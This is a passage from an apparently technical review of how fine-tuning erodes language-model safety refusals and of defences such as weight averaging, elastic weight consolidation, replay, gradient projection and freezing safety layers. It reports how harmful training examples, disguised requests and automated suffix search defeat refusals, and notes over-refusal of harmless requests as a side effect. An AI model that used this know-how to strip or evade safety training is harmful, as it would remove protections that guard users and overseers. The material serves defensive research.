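They then fine-tuned copies of the same model on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B started with an attack success rate of 2.1%. Training on the fifth of the data with the largest gradients raised the rate to 18.4%, a random fifth raised it to 12.7%, and the fifth closest to the median raised it to 5.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 3.2%, the corresponding rates were 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%. High-gradient examples therefore raised the rate about four to seven times as much as moderate ones. The models trained on them also ended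 up with output probabilities closer to the pretrained model's and further from the safety-trained model's, as elasticity would predict.

The high-gradient examples had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens against 54.6 for the moderate group, and weren't about dangerous subjects. Many came from classification and simple question answering. Chat models tend to give long answers, so they assign a very low probability to a one-word target, which produces a large gradient.

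The results of Alssum and colleagues fit this explanation badly. Training on film-review labels, which are about as short as answers can be, did far less damage than training on worked maths solutions. A model trained only to label sentences may sometimes reply to a harmful request with a label, which a judge would count as safe. If so, the 6.2% figure partly reflects a model that was labelling requests instead of answering them.

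Bach and colleagues turned their finding into a training method. It drops examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, computes gradients for the rest and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. In the four-task sequence, this reduced the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1 and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3. Training on random samples gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so using fewer examples explains only part of the reduction. The method needs no safety data, but training takes about 50% longer.

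The researchers also tried gradient clipping, which shrinks large gradients without discarding any examples. The best setting reduced Qwen2.5's rate only to 31.2%, and they concluded that the content of the examples matters more than the size of their gradients. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because their optimiser, AdamW, already scales each step according to the recent size of the gradients, so clipping may have changed the steps very little.

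### Losses from poor training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't have to damage safety. Starting from Qi and colleagues' settings, they varied the learning rate (the step size), the batch size and the number of batches averaged into each step. Smaller, steadier steps preserved more refusals but slowed learning, so the researchers added passes through the data.

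They also tested weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights alongside the ones in training:

θ_avg,t = η θ_avg,t−1 + (1 − η) θ_t

Here θ_t is the set of weights after step t, and η determines how much of the previous average to keep. These are the attack success rates on AdvBench after fine-tuning:

| Model and data | Ordinary settings | Best settings found | Weight averaging |
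|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |

Some data did almost no harm even without these changes. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Orca, a dataset of detailed explanations, the attack success rate was zero, and after 50,000 it was 0.19%, or one request in 520. Kim and colleagues compared Orca with a safety dataset and found too little similarity to explain the result. Orca's longer answers may be part of the reason, since Bach and colleagues traced much of the damage from Dolly to its short answers.

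The explanation for weight averaging is less convincing than the results. Kim and colleagues say that the average retains the original model's safety knowledge. But their best result on Dolly used η = 0.25, which leaves the original weights making up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. Either the procedure differed from the formula or the benefit has another source. A simpler experiment still supports the general idea. Merging the fine-tuned weights directly with the original ones lowered the attack success rate and kept general performance fairly steady.

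They also added random noise to the weights of the original model. At a certain level of noise, its refusals disappeared, while its general performance declined only slowly. This would explain why careless settings do so much damage to safety in particular. A user who checks only whether the model still gives good answers could miss the loss of refusals.

The earlier baselines from Alssum, Guo and Bach and their colleagues all used low-rank adaptation, with learning rates 2.5 to 10 times the rate Kim and colleagues used. High rates are normal for that method, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But each team kept its settings fixed, so the unprotected runs show how much safety training an ordinary user might lose, though a careful user could probably lose less.

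### How much of the loss is avoidable

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, better training settings led to 56% to 79% fewer harmful answers than ordinary fine-tuning, and weight averaging led to 83% to 97% fewer. If the original models already gave a few harmful answers, these methods prevented an even larger share of the harmful answers that fine-tuning added.

It is harder to tell whether the models learned as much, because Kim and colleagues measured usefulness mainly with MT-Bench, a general conversation test scored from 1 to 10. A model that had learned less from Dolly could score just as well on it, or better. After training on Dolly, models scored 4.33 with weight averaging and 4.46 with ordinary fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca, they scored 5.38 and 4.98.

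Bach and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they measured accuracy on the tasks the models were learning. Sample selection removed 77% of the rise in attack success for Qwen2.5 and 63% for Llama-3.1. Average task accuracy went from 59.1% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5 and from 46.5% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1. Most of the damage to safety in those runs therefore didn't help the models learn the tasks. The stability–plasticity tradeoff can explain at most 23% of the damage for Qwen2.5 and 37% for Llama-3.1, and possibly less, since a better method might remove more.

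There are also signs of a tradeoff between safety and task performance once the easily avoided safety losses have been prevented. When Bach and colleagues chose the examples with the smallest gradients instead of moderate ones, attack success fell by a further 1.8 to 5.0 points, but task accuracy also fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points. When Kim and colleagues raised η to 0.4, the attack success rate on Dolly reached zero, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29. The tradeoff exists in these models, but it probably accounts for a minority of the safety lost in ordinary fine-tuning.

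### What the tests measure

Nearly all these figures come from lists of a few hundred harmful requests, most of them direct. Kim and colleagues used weight averaging to protect a Llama-2 model, which answered under 3% of AdvBench requests harmfully, but 37% of a set of requests disguised to get past refusals. With ordinary fine-tuning, the figure for disguised requests was 57.5%. Neither the 37% nor the 57.5% shows how much of the weakness was there before the update.

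One of the scoring methods that Kim and colleagues used is also crude. It counts a reply as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!", so a reply that gives full instructions for a crime and mentions that it is illegal would pass. Harmfulness scores from GPT-4o also improved with tuned settings and weight averaging, so the main result doesn't depend on the phrase list. A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. With the best settings, Llama-2's score on harmless requests that resembled attacks fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, while weight averaging left it at 80.0%.

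Apart from the SEAgent experiment, these results provide little evidence about what a model does when it can act on a computer, and none of the tests measures deception or sabotage. The models are also small, mostly between 1 and 14 billion parameters, which matters if larger models do rebound faster. The longest sequence of separate updates, from Guo and colleagues, had only five stages, about as many updates as Cursor's Composer receives in a day.

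## Penalties and projections that steer updates away from the constraint

Gentler training settings reduce the damage an update does, but they contain no information about what the model should keep. Researchers in continual learning have developed training methods that use this information to discourage or remove weight changes that would harm earlier learning, while leaving the weights otherwise free to change. Several teams have applied these methods to refusals, treating safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one.

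### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which in effect attaches a spring to each weight. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θ*_i is the value of weight i after task A (its anchor), λ is the overall strength of the penalty, and F_i is the stiffness of that weight's spring. F_i comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to each weight:

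F_i = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²]

F_i also approximates the curvature of task A's loss near its minimum, so the penalty can substitute for that loss after the developer has discarded task A's data. To protect a safety constraint, the developer computes F_i on examples of refusals.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. When the penalty was equally strong for every weight, the network retained much more of the first task than it did with no penalty, but it couldn't learn the second properly. When F_i set the penalty's strength for each weight, the network learned the second task and retained the first.

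However, EWC penalises changes to each weight separately. Suppose a refusal depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't affect the refusal, but EWC penalises this as heavily as raising both by that amount. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing combinations of weights preserved safety better than freezing individual weights in a language model. Freezing the 10% of individual weights most relevant to safety lowered a measure of harmfulness after fine-tuning from 53.8 to 34.0. Rewriting the weights as combinations chosen from the model's activity on safety examples, and freezing 10% of those, lowered it to 14.7.

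The penalty's strength on each weight can also be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a single Atari game, then added noise only where changes should have had no effect according to the Fisher information. This lowered the score as much as noise spread according to the Fisher estimates. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. In a model with a safety constraint, an update could change those weights with almost no penalty, even if the constraint depended on them.

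### The penalty in one dimension

Suppose a model has a single weight w, its safe value is 0, and a new task would be best served by w = 1. The safety loss is ½w² and the task loss is ½(w − 1)², so the two have equal curvature. With a penalty of strength 9, training minimises

½(w − 1)² + (9/2)w²

The slope is zero when (w − 1) + 9w = 0, which gives w = 0.1, so the weight settles 10% of the way to the new task's optimum. For a penalty of strength λ, the fraction is 1/(1 + λ). This shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite penalty keeps the weight fixed if the new task favors a different value.

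A movement of 10% may be harmless, since it adds only 1% of the safety loss that going the whole way would add. What happens over many updates depends on the anchor. If the developer keeps it at 0, a second update towards the same target leaves the weight at 0.1, and so does a hundredth. If the developer resets the anchor to the current weight after each update, every update covers 10% of the remaining distance:

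w_n = 1 − 0.9^n

Ten updates then cover 65% of the distance and add 42% of the full safety loss. If the constraint permits values of w up to 0.2, the model with the reset anchor violates it on the third update, while the model with the original anchor never does.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues described a separate penalty around each earlier task's solution, which in this example also keeps the weight at 0.1. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that this counts task A's data twice, because task B's solution already reflects a penalty for leaving task A's. His corrected version uses one penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the summed stiffness of all tasks so far. Later online versions of EWC also keep a single anchor and accumulate importance, according to *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026). If each update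 in the example adds a stiffness of 1, Huszár's rule gives w_n = n/(9 + n), so the weight has moved 53% of the distance after ten updates.

Separate penalties tend to favour earlier tasks, which Huszár called an unwanted bias. That objection is fair if all tasks matter equally, but the bias is desirable for a developer who wants a safety constraint to take priority over everything the model learns later.

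Developers do reset anchors in reinforcement learning, where the penalty usually applies to the model's outputs and is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that this term came to dominate the loss as training went on and the updates shrank, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a way to calculate the effect. If each round of training converges, the optimum in round i is the same as with the original reference and a penalty i times weaker. By the tenth round, the penalty for moving away from the original model is therefore effectively a tenth as strong. Resetting the reference makes sense when the aim is to improve at mathematics,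 but it is a poor way to preserve refusals.

A fixed anchor does limit movement. The task loss can't be negative, so if training doesn't increase the total loss, the final penalty can't exceed the task loss at the start:

Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)² ≤ L_B(θ*)

In the one-weight example, this keeps w within a third of a unit of the anchor. But the limit depends on the data. If a customer's data has its optimum at w = 10, the same penalty lets the weight move to 1. A developer could measure the starting loss and raise λ to compensate, but weights with an F_i of zero could still move any distance. As with any cap on the size of a change, the developer would also have to prove that everything within the limit is safe.

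### Old outputs, old examples and merged weights

Distillation penalises changes in what the network computes, without directly restricting changes to its weights. In the version that Alssum and colleagues adapted, called Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the developer keeps a copy of the safe model and runs it on the customer's data alongside the model in training. The penalty is the squared difference between the two models' last hidden states, the internal numbers from which each model computes its next token. This requires no safety examples, but if the customer's data consists of maths problems, training never compares the two models on a harmful request.

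Replay fills that gap by mixing stored examples of the old task into the new training. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores harmful requests along with z, the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token, and adds the penalty

λ E[‖f_θ(x) − z‖²]

where f_θ(x) is the current model's scores for the same request. Because the stored scores never change, this is a fixed anchor on outputs. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that keeping a model's output probabilities close to the old ones on replayed data prevented forgetting better than simply training on the replayed text. Replay also allowed high learning rates without much forgetting, though the paper shows that limited capacity puts a floor under how far forgetting can fall.

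Developers already use replay outside such experiments. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes supplementing later training with part of a base model's original training data and new examples generated by the unmodified model.

Merging takes place after training. MagMax, the method that Alssum and colleagues tested, compares how far each weight moved from the base model during safety training and during the later fine-tuning. It keeps the larger movement, multiplies it by a scaling factor and adds it to the base model. The size of a movement is a crude guide to its importance for refusals, since a small change in a sensitive weight can affect refusals more than a large change elsewhere.

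### The comparison in *Unforgotten Safety*

Alssum and colleagues tried these methods on the Llama-2-7B model that they had taught to refuse. They also tested two other methods that store safety examples. Refresh Learning adds a brief unlearning step before each batch of training. A-GEM computes a gradient on the stored examples and removes the part of a training step that would raise their loss. The stored examples amounted to 5% of the customer's data, or 250 for the maths and film-review tasks and 500 for programming. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on the new task:

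| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |
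| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |

The methods that store safety examples did best and reduced accuracy only slightly. DER's accuracy in maths was 2.8 points lower than that of unprotected training, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 500 problems. EWC failed to prevent most of the damage in maths. In programming it prevented more, but it reduced the model's accuracy by more than half. Both results could be because EWC treats weights one at a time, so its penalty can be weak along a harmful combination of weights and strong along a useful one.

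The researchers then replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful examples, so that the new task directly opposed the old one. DER's attack success rates rose only to between 1.7% and 5.9%. A-GEM's rose to 16.6% on maths, 15.0% on film reviews and 6.8% on programming. With 30% harmful data in the maths task, DER's rate was still only 4.8%. LwF's rate was 55.6% when the harmful share was 20%. Its reported rates at 10% are identical to those in the table above on all three tasks, which is suspicious, so its safety may collapse at a smaller harmful share than the figures suggest.

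DER also needed few examples. With 10% harmful data, cutting the stored requests from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate on the maths task from 2.3% to 3.5%. The harmful requests in the tests came from different sources than the stored ones, so the protection extended beyond the stored requests. But the stored requests were openly harmful, and the comparison includes no separate test of requests disguised to get past refusals.

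Some of this safety came from refusing too much. After training on the maths data with 10% harmful examples, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, against 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% without protection. *DataRx* (2026) varied the amount of safety data mixed into maths training and also found that better safety generally came with more unnecessary refusals. With one safety dataset, a small number of examples helped a lot, but adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again. The paper suggests that the model had overfitted to the kinds of risk in those examples.

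### Projection at right angles

Projection removes part of each training step. If u is a direction of length one in which the weights must not move, and g is the gradient of the new task, the developer trains with

g̃ = g − (g · u)u

With several such directions at right angles to each other, the developer subtracts the component along each. In the model with two weights, moving only w₂ was a projection of this kind, and it preserved the constraint exactly because that model was linear. For a step Δ in a real network, the safety loss is approximately

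L_safe(θ + Δ) ≈ L_safe(θ) + g_safe · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

where g_safe is the gradient of the safety loss and H describes its curvature. Making Δ perpendicular to g_safe sets the middle term to zero, which is what it means to protect to first order. The curvature term remains. Halving the step divides it by four, so many small steps do less damage than a few large ones covering the same distance, provided the developer measures g_safe afresh each time.

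When a model already refuses well, its average safety gradient is close to zero, so it gives updates no useful direction to avoid. Some methods therefore use the Fisher information to find the combinations of weights to which refusals are most sensitive. These methods account for the sharpest curvature, but only at the weights where the developer measured it.

Springer and colleagues argue that projection accounts only for the directions that are sensitive at the start of training, but their theorem about bending paths doesn't cover training with projection. If the developer removes a set of directions from every step, the weights can't move along those directions, however the path bends. Other directions could still become sensitive as the weights change.

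The optimiser can also undo a projection, because optimisers such as AdamW rescale the step for each weight separately. The gradient (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1), but if the optimiser halves the second number, the step becomes (1, −0.5), which is not. To avoid this, a developer has to project the final step as well as the gradient.

### Projecting safety updates to spare general skills

Projection works the same way mathematically whatever the protected directions represent, so it can also protect a model's general skills from damage during safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They computed gradients on small sets of ordinary examples, typically 200 for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness, and removed those gradient directions from each safety update.

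Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.3% on a test of following instructions before safety training. Two stages of ordinary safety training lowered this to 51.9%, but with projection the score was 64.0%. On StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to harmful requests, the model scored 97.1 with projection and 95.5 without. Merging the safety-trained weights with the earlier ones brought instruction following back only to 60.4% and cut the StrongREJECT score to 73.4. Projection worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B. It raised the instruction-following score from 43.3% to 57.7%, still below the original 67.3%, and lowered the StrongREJECT score from 99.9 to 94.5.

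Sun and colleagues also tested projection when the developer measures only some of the relevant directions. In a single stage of safety training, Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.33% to 1.57%. With projection, the score was 1.94% using only the helpfulness gradient, 3.17% using only the truthfulness gradient, and 3.35% using both. The projection therefore protected mainly what the reference examples measured, so one built to protect refusals of weapons requests can't be assumed to protect honesty.

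The projection helped less when the researchers recomputed the sensitive directions less often. The model scored 3.35% when they recomputed every five steps, 2.91% when they did so every ten, and 1.50% when they never did, which was no better than using no projection. These are small differences on a test the model nearly always fails, but they are what one would expect if the sensitive directions change during training. Sun and colleagues say their method is theoretically guaranteed to preserve skills, but their derivation is first-order, so it covers only small steps and the skills they measured.

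### Whether safety has directions of its own

Projection can preserve safety with little loss of performance on new tasks only if the directions that matter for safety are mostly different from the ones that new tasks need. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) doubt that they are. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. They then removed the components of the finished update that lay along the main directions in which alignment training had moved the weights. Harmfulness fell, but maths accuracy also fell, and it fell faster than when they removed random directions. They concluded that any update along these directions has a large effect, good or bad.

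Safe LoRA repairs a finished update by projection. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that the method takes the difference in weights between an aligned and an unaligned model, and projects the update onto the space defined by that difference if the two are too dissimilar. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, Safe LoRA left attack success rates of 24.4% on maths, 35.5% on programming and 72.4% on film reviews, which is strong evidence against this type of repair.

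The evidence is weaker against projection during training. If the developer removes a direction from every step, training can still reach the same task performance by moving the weights in other directions, as the larger move in w₂ did in the two-weight model. When the developer projects a finished update, no training follows to compensate. Ponkshe and colleagues also chose their directions by how far the weights had moved in earlier training, which doesn't measure how sensitive refusals are to those directions.

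### SafeAnchor over several domains

SafeAnchor, by Guo and colleagues, combines projection during training with a penalty and replay. It computes the Fisher information on 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers. In each layer it adapts, about eight combinations of weights account for 90% of the sensitivity. SafeAnchor removes these combinations from the task's gradient, less strictly in layers that matter less for safety. It also penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the same examples. After training on each domain, it recomputes the sensitive directions and tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the safety score has dropped by more than 5%, it trains the model on the safety examples again for 200 steps.

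Llama-2-7B-Chat had a safety score of 91.4 before it learned five domains in turn. SafeGrad removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with safety, while interleaving mixes 10% safety examples into the training data.

| Method | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |
| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
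| Interleaving | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |

EWC scored 52.1 after the first three domains, not much above the 43.6 for unprotected training. SafeAnchor's average accuracy on those domains was 61.4%, compared with 62.7% for unprotected training and 38.2% before any fine-tuning, so it kept about 95% of the accuracy gain from unprotected training.

Projection accounted for most of the safety gain. Adding strict projection to ordinary training raised the safety score after three domains from 43.6 to 79.6, though it lowered domain accuracy by 4.4 points. Loosening the projection in less sensitive layers recovered more than half of that accuracy and also raised the safety score to 82.4. A looser projection should protect less, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why it protected more. When they didn't recompute the directions between domains, the full method scored 80.1 instead of 85.2,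 a smaller drop from using old measurements than Sun and colleagues found.

Interleaving did much worse here than replay did for Alssum and colleagues. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high and trained on several domains, and their score includes truthfulness and social bias, which examples of refusals may do little to protect. Their model also learned from the text of the stored answers, without DER's record of the original model's scores. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most, but near-perfect results after one update don't show that simple replay will still work after five.

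SafeAnchor doesn't stop the decline either. After three domains, an attacker who used 20 rounds of automated search to add text to each request got past the model's refusals about 22% of the time. The safety score fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points with each domain, with no sign of levelling off. One likely reason is that SafeAnchor's penalty compares the model's outputs with those of the version that finished the previous domain, so each domain's losses become part of the standard for the next. Guo and colleagues report no test of a penalty that always compares the model with the original, although storing the original model's outputs on 500 examples would take very little space.

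## Freezing the part of the network that carries the constraint

Penalties and most projections leave every weight free to move a little. Parameter isolation, another family of continual-learning methods, assigns some weights to each task and freezes them once the network has learned it, so later training can't change them. To apply this to safety, a developer would find the part of the network that produces refusals and freeze it before training on anything else.

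### Separate weights for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained an agent on a series of video games by building a new network, which they called a column, for each game. Once the first column had learned its game, they froze it and added a second column with random weights. Each layer of the second column takes input from the layer below it and from the same level of the first column:

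h_i^(2) = f(W_i h_{i−1}^(2) + U_i h_{i−1}^(1))

Here h_i^(k) is the activity of layer i in column k, W_i and U_i are trainable weights, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The connections run only from old columns to new ones. No trainable weight lies between the first column's input and its output, so later training cannot change how the column plays its game on any input, which no penalty can guarantee.

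Isolation didn't prevent useful learning either. On Atari games, two-column networks averaged 132% of the score of a network trained only on the target game, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged 133%. But each new column connects to all the earlier ones, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, according to *Continual Learning* (2020).

In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) fitted several tasks into one network of fixed size. They took a network that classified photographs, set the smallest 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, retrained the rest to recover most of the lost accuracy, and froze them. They then trained the zeroed weights on a new task, and repeated the process. The first pruning raised the error on the original task from 28.4% to 30.9%. The error stayed at 30.9% after three more tasks (birds, cars and flowers) were added, but rose to 39.2%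 when the tasks were added using Learning without Forgetting instead. On birds, the packed network had an error of 25.0%, close to the 22.6% of a network trained only on birds. But each new task leaves fewer free weights. If each task keeps a quarter of the weights available to it, 42% are still free after three tasks and less than 6% after ten.

### Knowing which task it is

Both methods work only if something identifies the current task. A progressive network has to select a column, and a packed network has to select a mask, the list of weights to switch on. Mallya and Lazebnik note that their network can't perform all its tasks at once, because switching on the later weights changes what the earlier ones compute.

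Needing a label for each task is a minor inconvenience when the tasks are classifying birds and cars, but it is most of the problem for refusals. Even a perfectly preserved refusal column would help only if the system used it whenever a harmful request arrived. People who want help with a weapon don't label their requests as harmful, so the system would first have to recognise them.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, built a system with this kind of switch. After a customer has fine-tuned a model, they train a small add-on to two of its layers to restore refusals, and activate it only for requests that look harmful. To decide, they compare the model's internal state on the request, r, with its states on N harmful reference prompts, a_i, and N harmless ones, b_i:

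S = (1/N) Σ_i [cos(r, a_i) − cos(r, b_i)]

The cosine measures how closely two states point in the same direction, and the add-on is active when S is above zero. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, 10% of the customer's 1,000 examples were harmful and the rest were film-review sentences to classify. The add-on cut the share of unsafe answers from 11.4% to zero, and accuracy on film reviews stayed at 92.43%, presumably because few or no reviews activated it. However, the add-on stays off for any harmful request that scores below zero, so the damaged model answers it alone. The score also depends on the internal states of a model that the customer's training has changed, so a further update could make the stored reference states outdated.

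### Safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes freezing part of a single network, which avoids the need for a switch. The paper reports that a small group of consecutive layers in the middle of a model is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. The researchers looked for the group's exact boundaries by scaling the weights of different layers and measuring how often the model refused harmless requests. Fine-tuning with these "safety layers" frozen preserved much more safety than full fine-tuning, kept performance on the new task and needed less computation.

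Other studies have located safety in different parts of the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes refusals to blocks in the middle of the network and to the MLP layers, which process each token separately. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage in the middle-to-late layers. Kim and colleagues froze combinations of weights and argue that safety is spread over many individual weights. Freezing the most safety-relevant 30% of these in Llama-2-7B cut their measure of harmfulness after fine-tuning from 53.8 to 21.4, but freezing 50% only lowered it to 18.4, about a third of the score with no weights frozen.

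These findings may all be correct, because the layers where a model recognises a harmful request need not be the ones where training damages the safety constraint.

### A frozen score and a trainable decision

Suppose a network has two parts. The first is frozen, and computes a harm score s(x) between 0 and 1 for each request x. The second is trainable, and multiplies the score by a weight w to decide what to do:

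refuse if w · s(x) ≥ 0.5

With w = 1, the model refuses every request that scores 0.5 or more. If a customer fine-tunes it on programming questions, one of them might ask how to kill a stuck process and score 0.6. The model will answer that question only if w falls below about 0.83, and it will then also answer every other request that scores 0.6 or less. If training pushes w below 0.5, even a score of 1 is too low to trigger a refusal.

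The frozen part continues to give a request for nerve-agent instructions a score of 0.98, and a hash of its weights still matches the original. Freezing has preserved the model's ability to recognise the request, but the constraint concerns how the model responds to it.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found something similar in real models, although they froze nothing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on about 10,000 refusals, after which none of their harmful test requests succeeded. Fine-tuning all the model's weights on just 100 harmless examples then raised the attack success rate to 59.6%. Much of what the model needed in order to refuse had evidently survived. When the researchers decoded each layer's internal state as if it were the final layer's, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores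 for compliance words rose sooner and went higher. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the attack success rate to 2.1% with no change to the weights, and training on ten safety examples reduced it to zero.

They located the cause in the final layer, because copying that layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because very little computation remains after the final layer, so copying its state is close to copying the answer. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it means that changes in the later layers were overriding an intact refusal signal. The training was also fairly rough, and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 16 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 5 points, though, and the success rate of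 attacks on it still rose from zero to 67.5%.

### Freezing layers in six models

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether freezing the right layers protects refusals in six models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B and its relative Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B.

To find the layers, they ran a safe model and a damaged copy side by side on the same text. At every token, they overwrote one layer's state in the damaged copy with the safe model's state. Doing this in the early layers had almost no effect, but refusals returned abruptly once the overwritten layer was deep enough, about halfway up in Llama-3.1-8B. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training that had caused the damage.

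Freezing over half of a model might protect refusals only because fewer weights are left to train. To test this, Lee and colleagues also froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the network. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models explicitly refused after training on 5 to 25 harmful examples, depending on the model. Each range covers three training runs, and every model refused at least 91% before this training.

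| Model | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Equal number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

Freezing the located layers kept refusals almost intact in Llama and the smaller OLMo, and the control shows that the position of the frozen layers mattered. Freezing protected refusals only partly in Tulu and Qwen. The Yi result is weak evidence about position, because each freeze covered 40 of the model's 48 layers, so the two freezes shared at least 32. The larger OLMo kept refusing after a few harmful examples even with nothing frozen, so it couldn't be used to test the method.

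A company that offers fine-tuning is more likely to receive a useful dataset that accidentally includes some harmful examples. Lee and colleagues simulated this with sets of 100 examples, testing only Llama-3.1-8B. With 5% harmful examples, the model with frozen layers still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 10% with nothing frozen and 2% to 6% with the control. It also learned most of the new task. Its loss on reference answers it hadn't seen fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 for unprotected training. With 15% harmful examples, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%.

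The number of harmful examples may matter more than their share, so this result does not establish 5% as a safe limit. Five per cent of 100 examples is five, and when Llama was trained on harmful examples alone, freezing still worked with ten but had failed by 25. A customer with 10,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, would be training on 500 harmful ones, far more than freezing withstood in these tests.

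The refusal figures understate the protection somewhat. They count only replies that contain an explicit refusal, and some models with frozen layers instead repeated the request and remarked that it was illegal. With 15% harmful examples, a separate judge model rated 42% to 66% of the replies as unsafe when the located layers were frozen, compared with 82% to 98% when no layers were frozen.

### Finding a behaviour and protecting it

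Freezing failed on all six models when the training was intended to remove refusals. The frozen layers hadn't changed, and a separately trained probe could still largely distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Llama, the layer at which copying the safe model's state restored refusals had moved from 15 to 27 or 28, well above the frozen layers.

The experiment that located the layers could not have ruled this out. It showed that a healthy state at layer 15 was enough to produce refusals when the later layers were set as they were in that damaged copy. A developer who freezes the lower layers needs a healthy state at that depth to produce refusals under every setting of the later layers that training can reach. Finding where a behaviour is computed doesn't show that it can be protected there. Lee and colleagues point to an earlier example from knowledge editing, where the layer to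 which researchers traced a fact was not the best one to edit.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tries to make refusals less dependent on one location. It freezes the neurons (individual units) that matter most for safety, temporarily switches off the most important of these, and fine-tunes the model so that other neurons learn to do the same job. It then switches the originals back on. This defeated attacks that work by disabling selected neurons. This redundancy is useful, but it doesn't remove the weakness in the two-part example, where the trainable part could ignore ten harm scores as easily as one.

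### Giving the frozen part the last word

Freezing is sufficient if the frozen part has the last word on the output. In the two-part example, the developer would freeze the decision rule along with the score:

output(x) = a refusal if s(x) ≥ 0.5, and g_θ(x) otherwise

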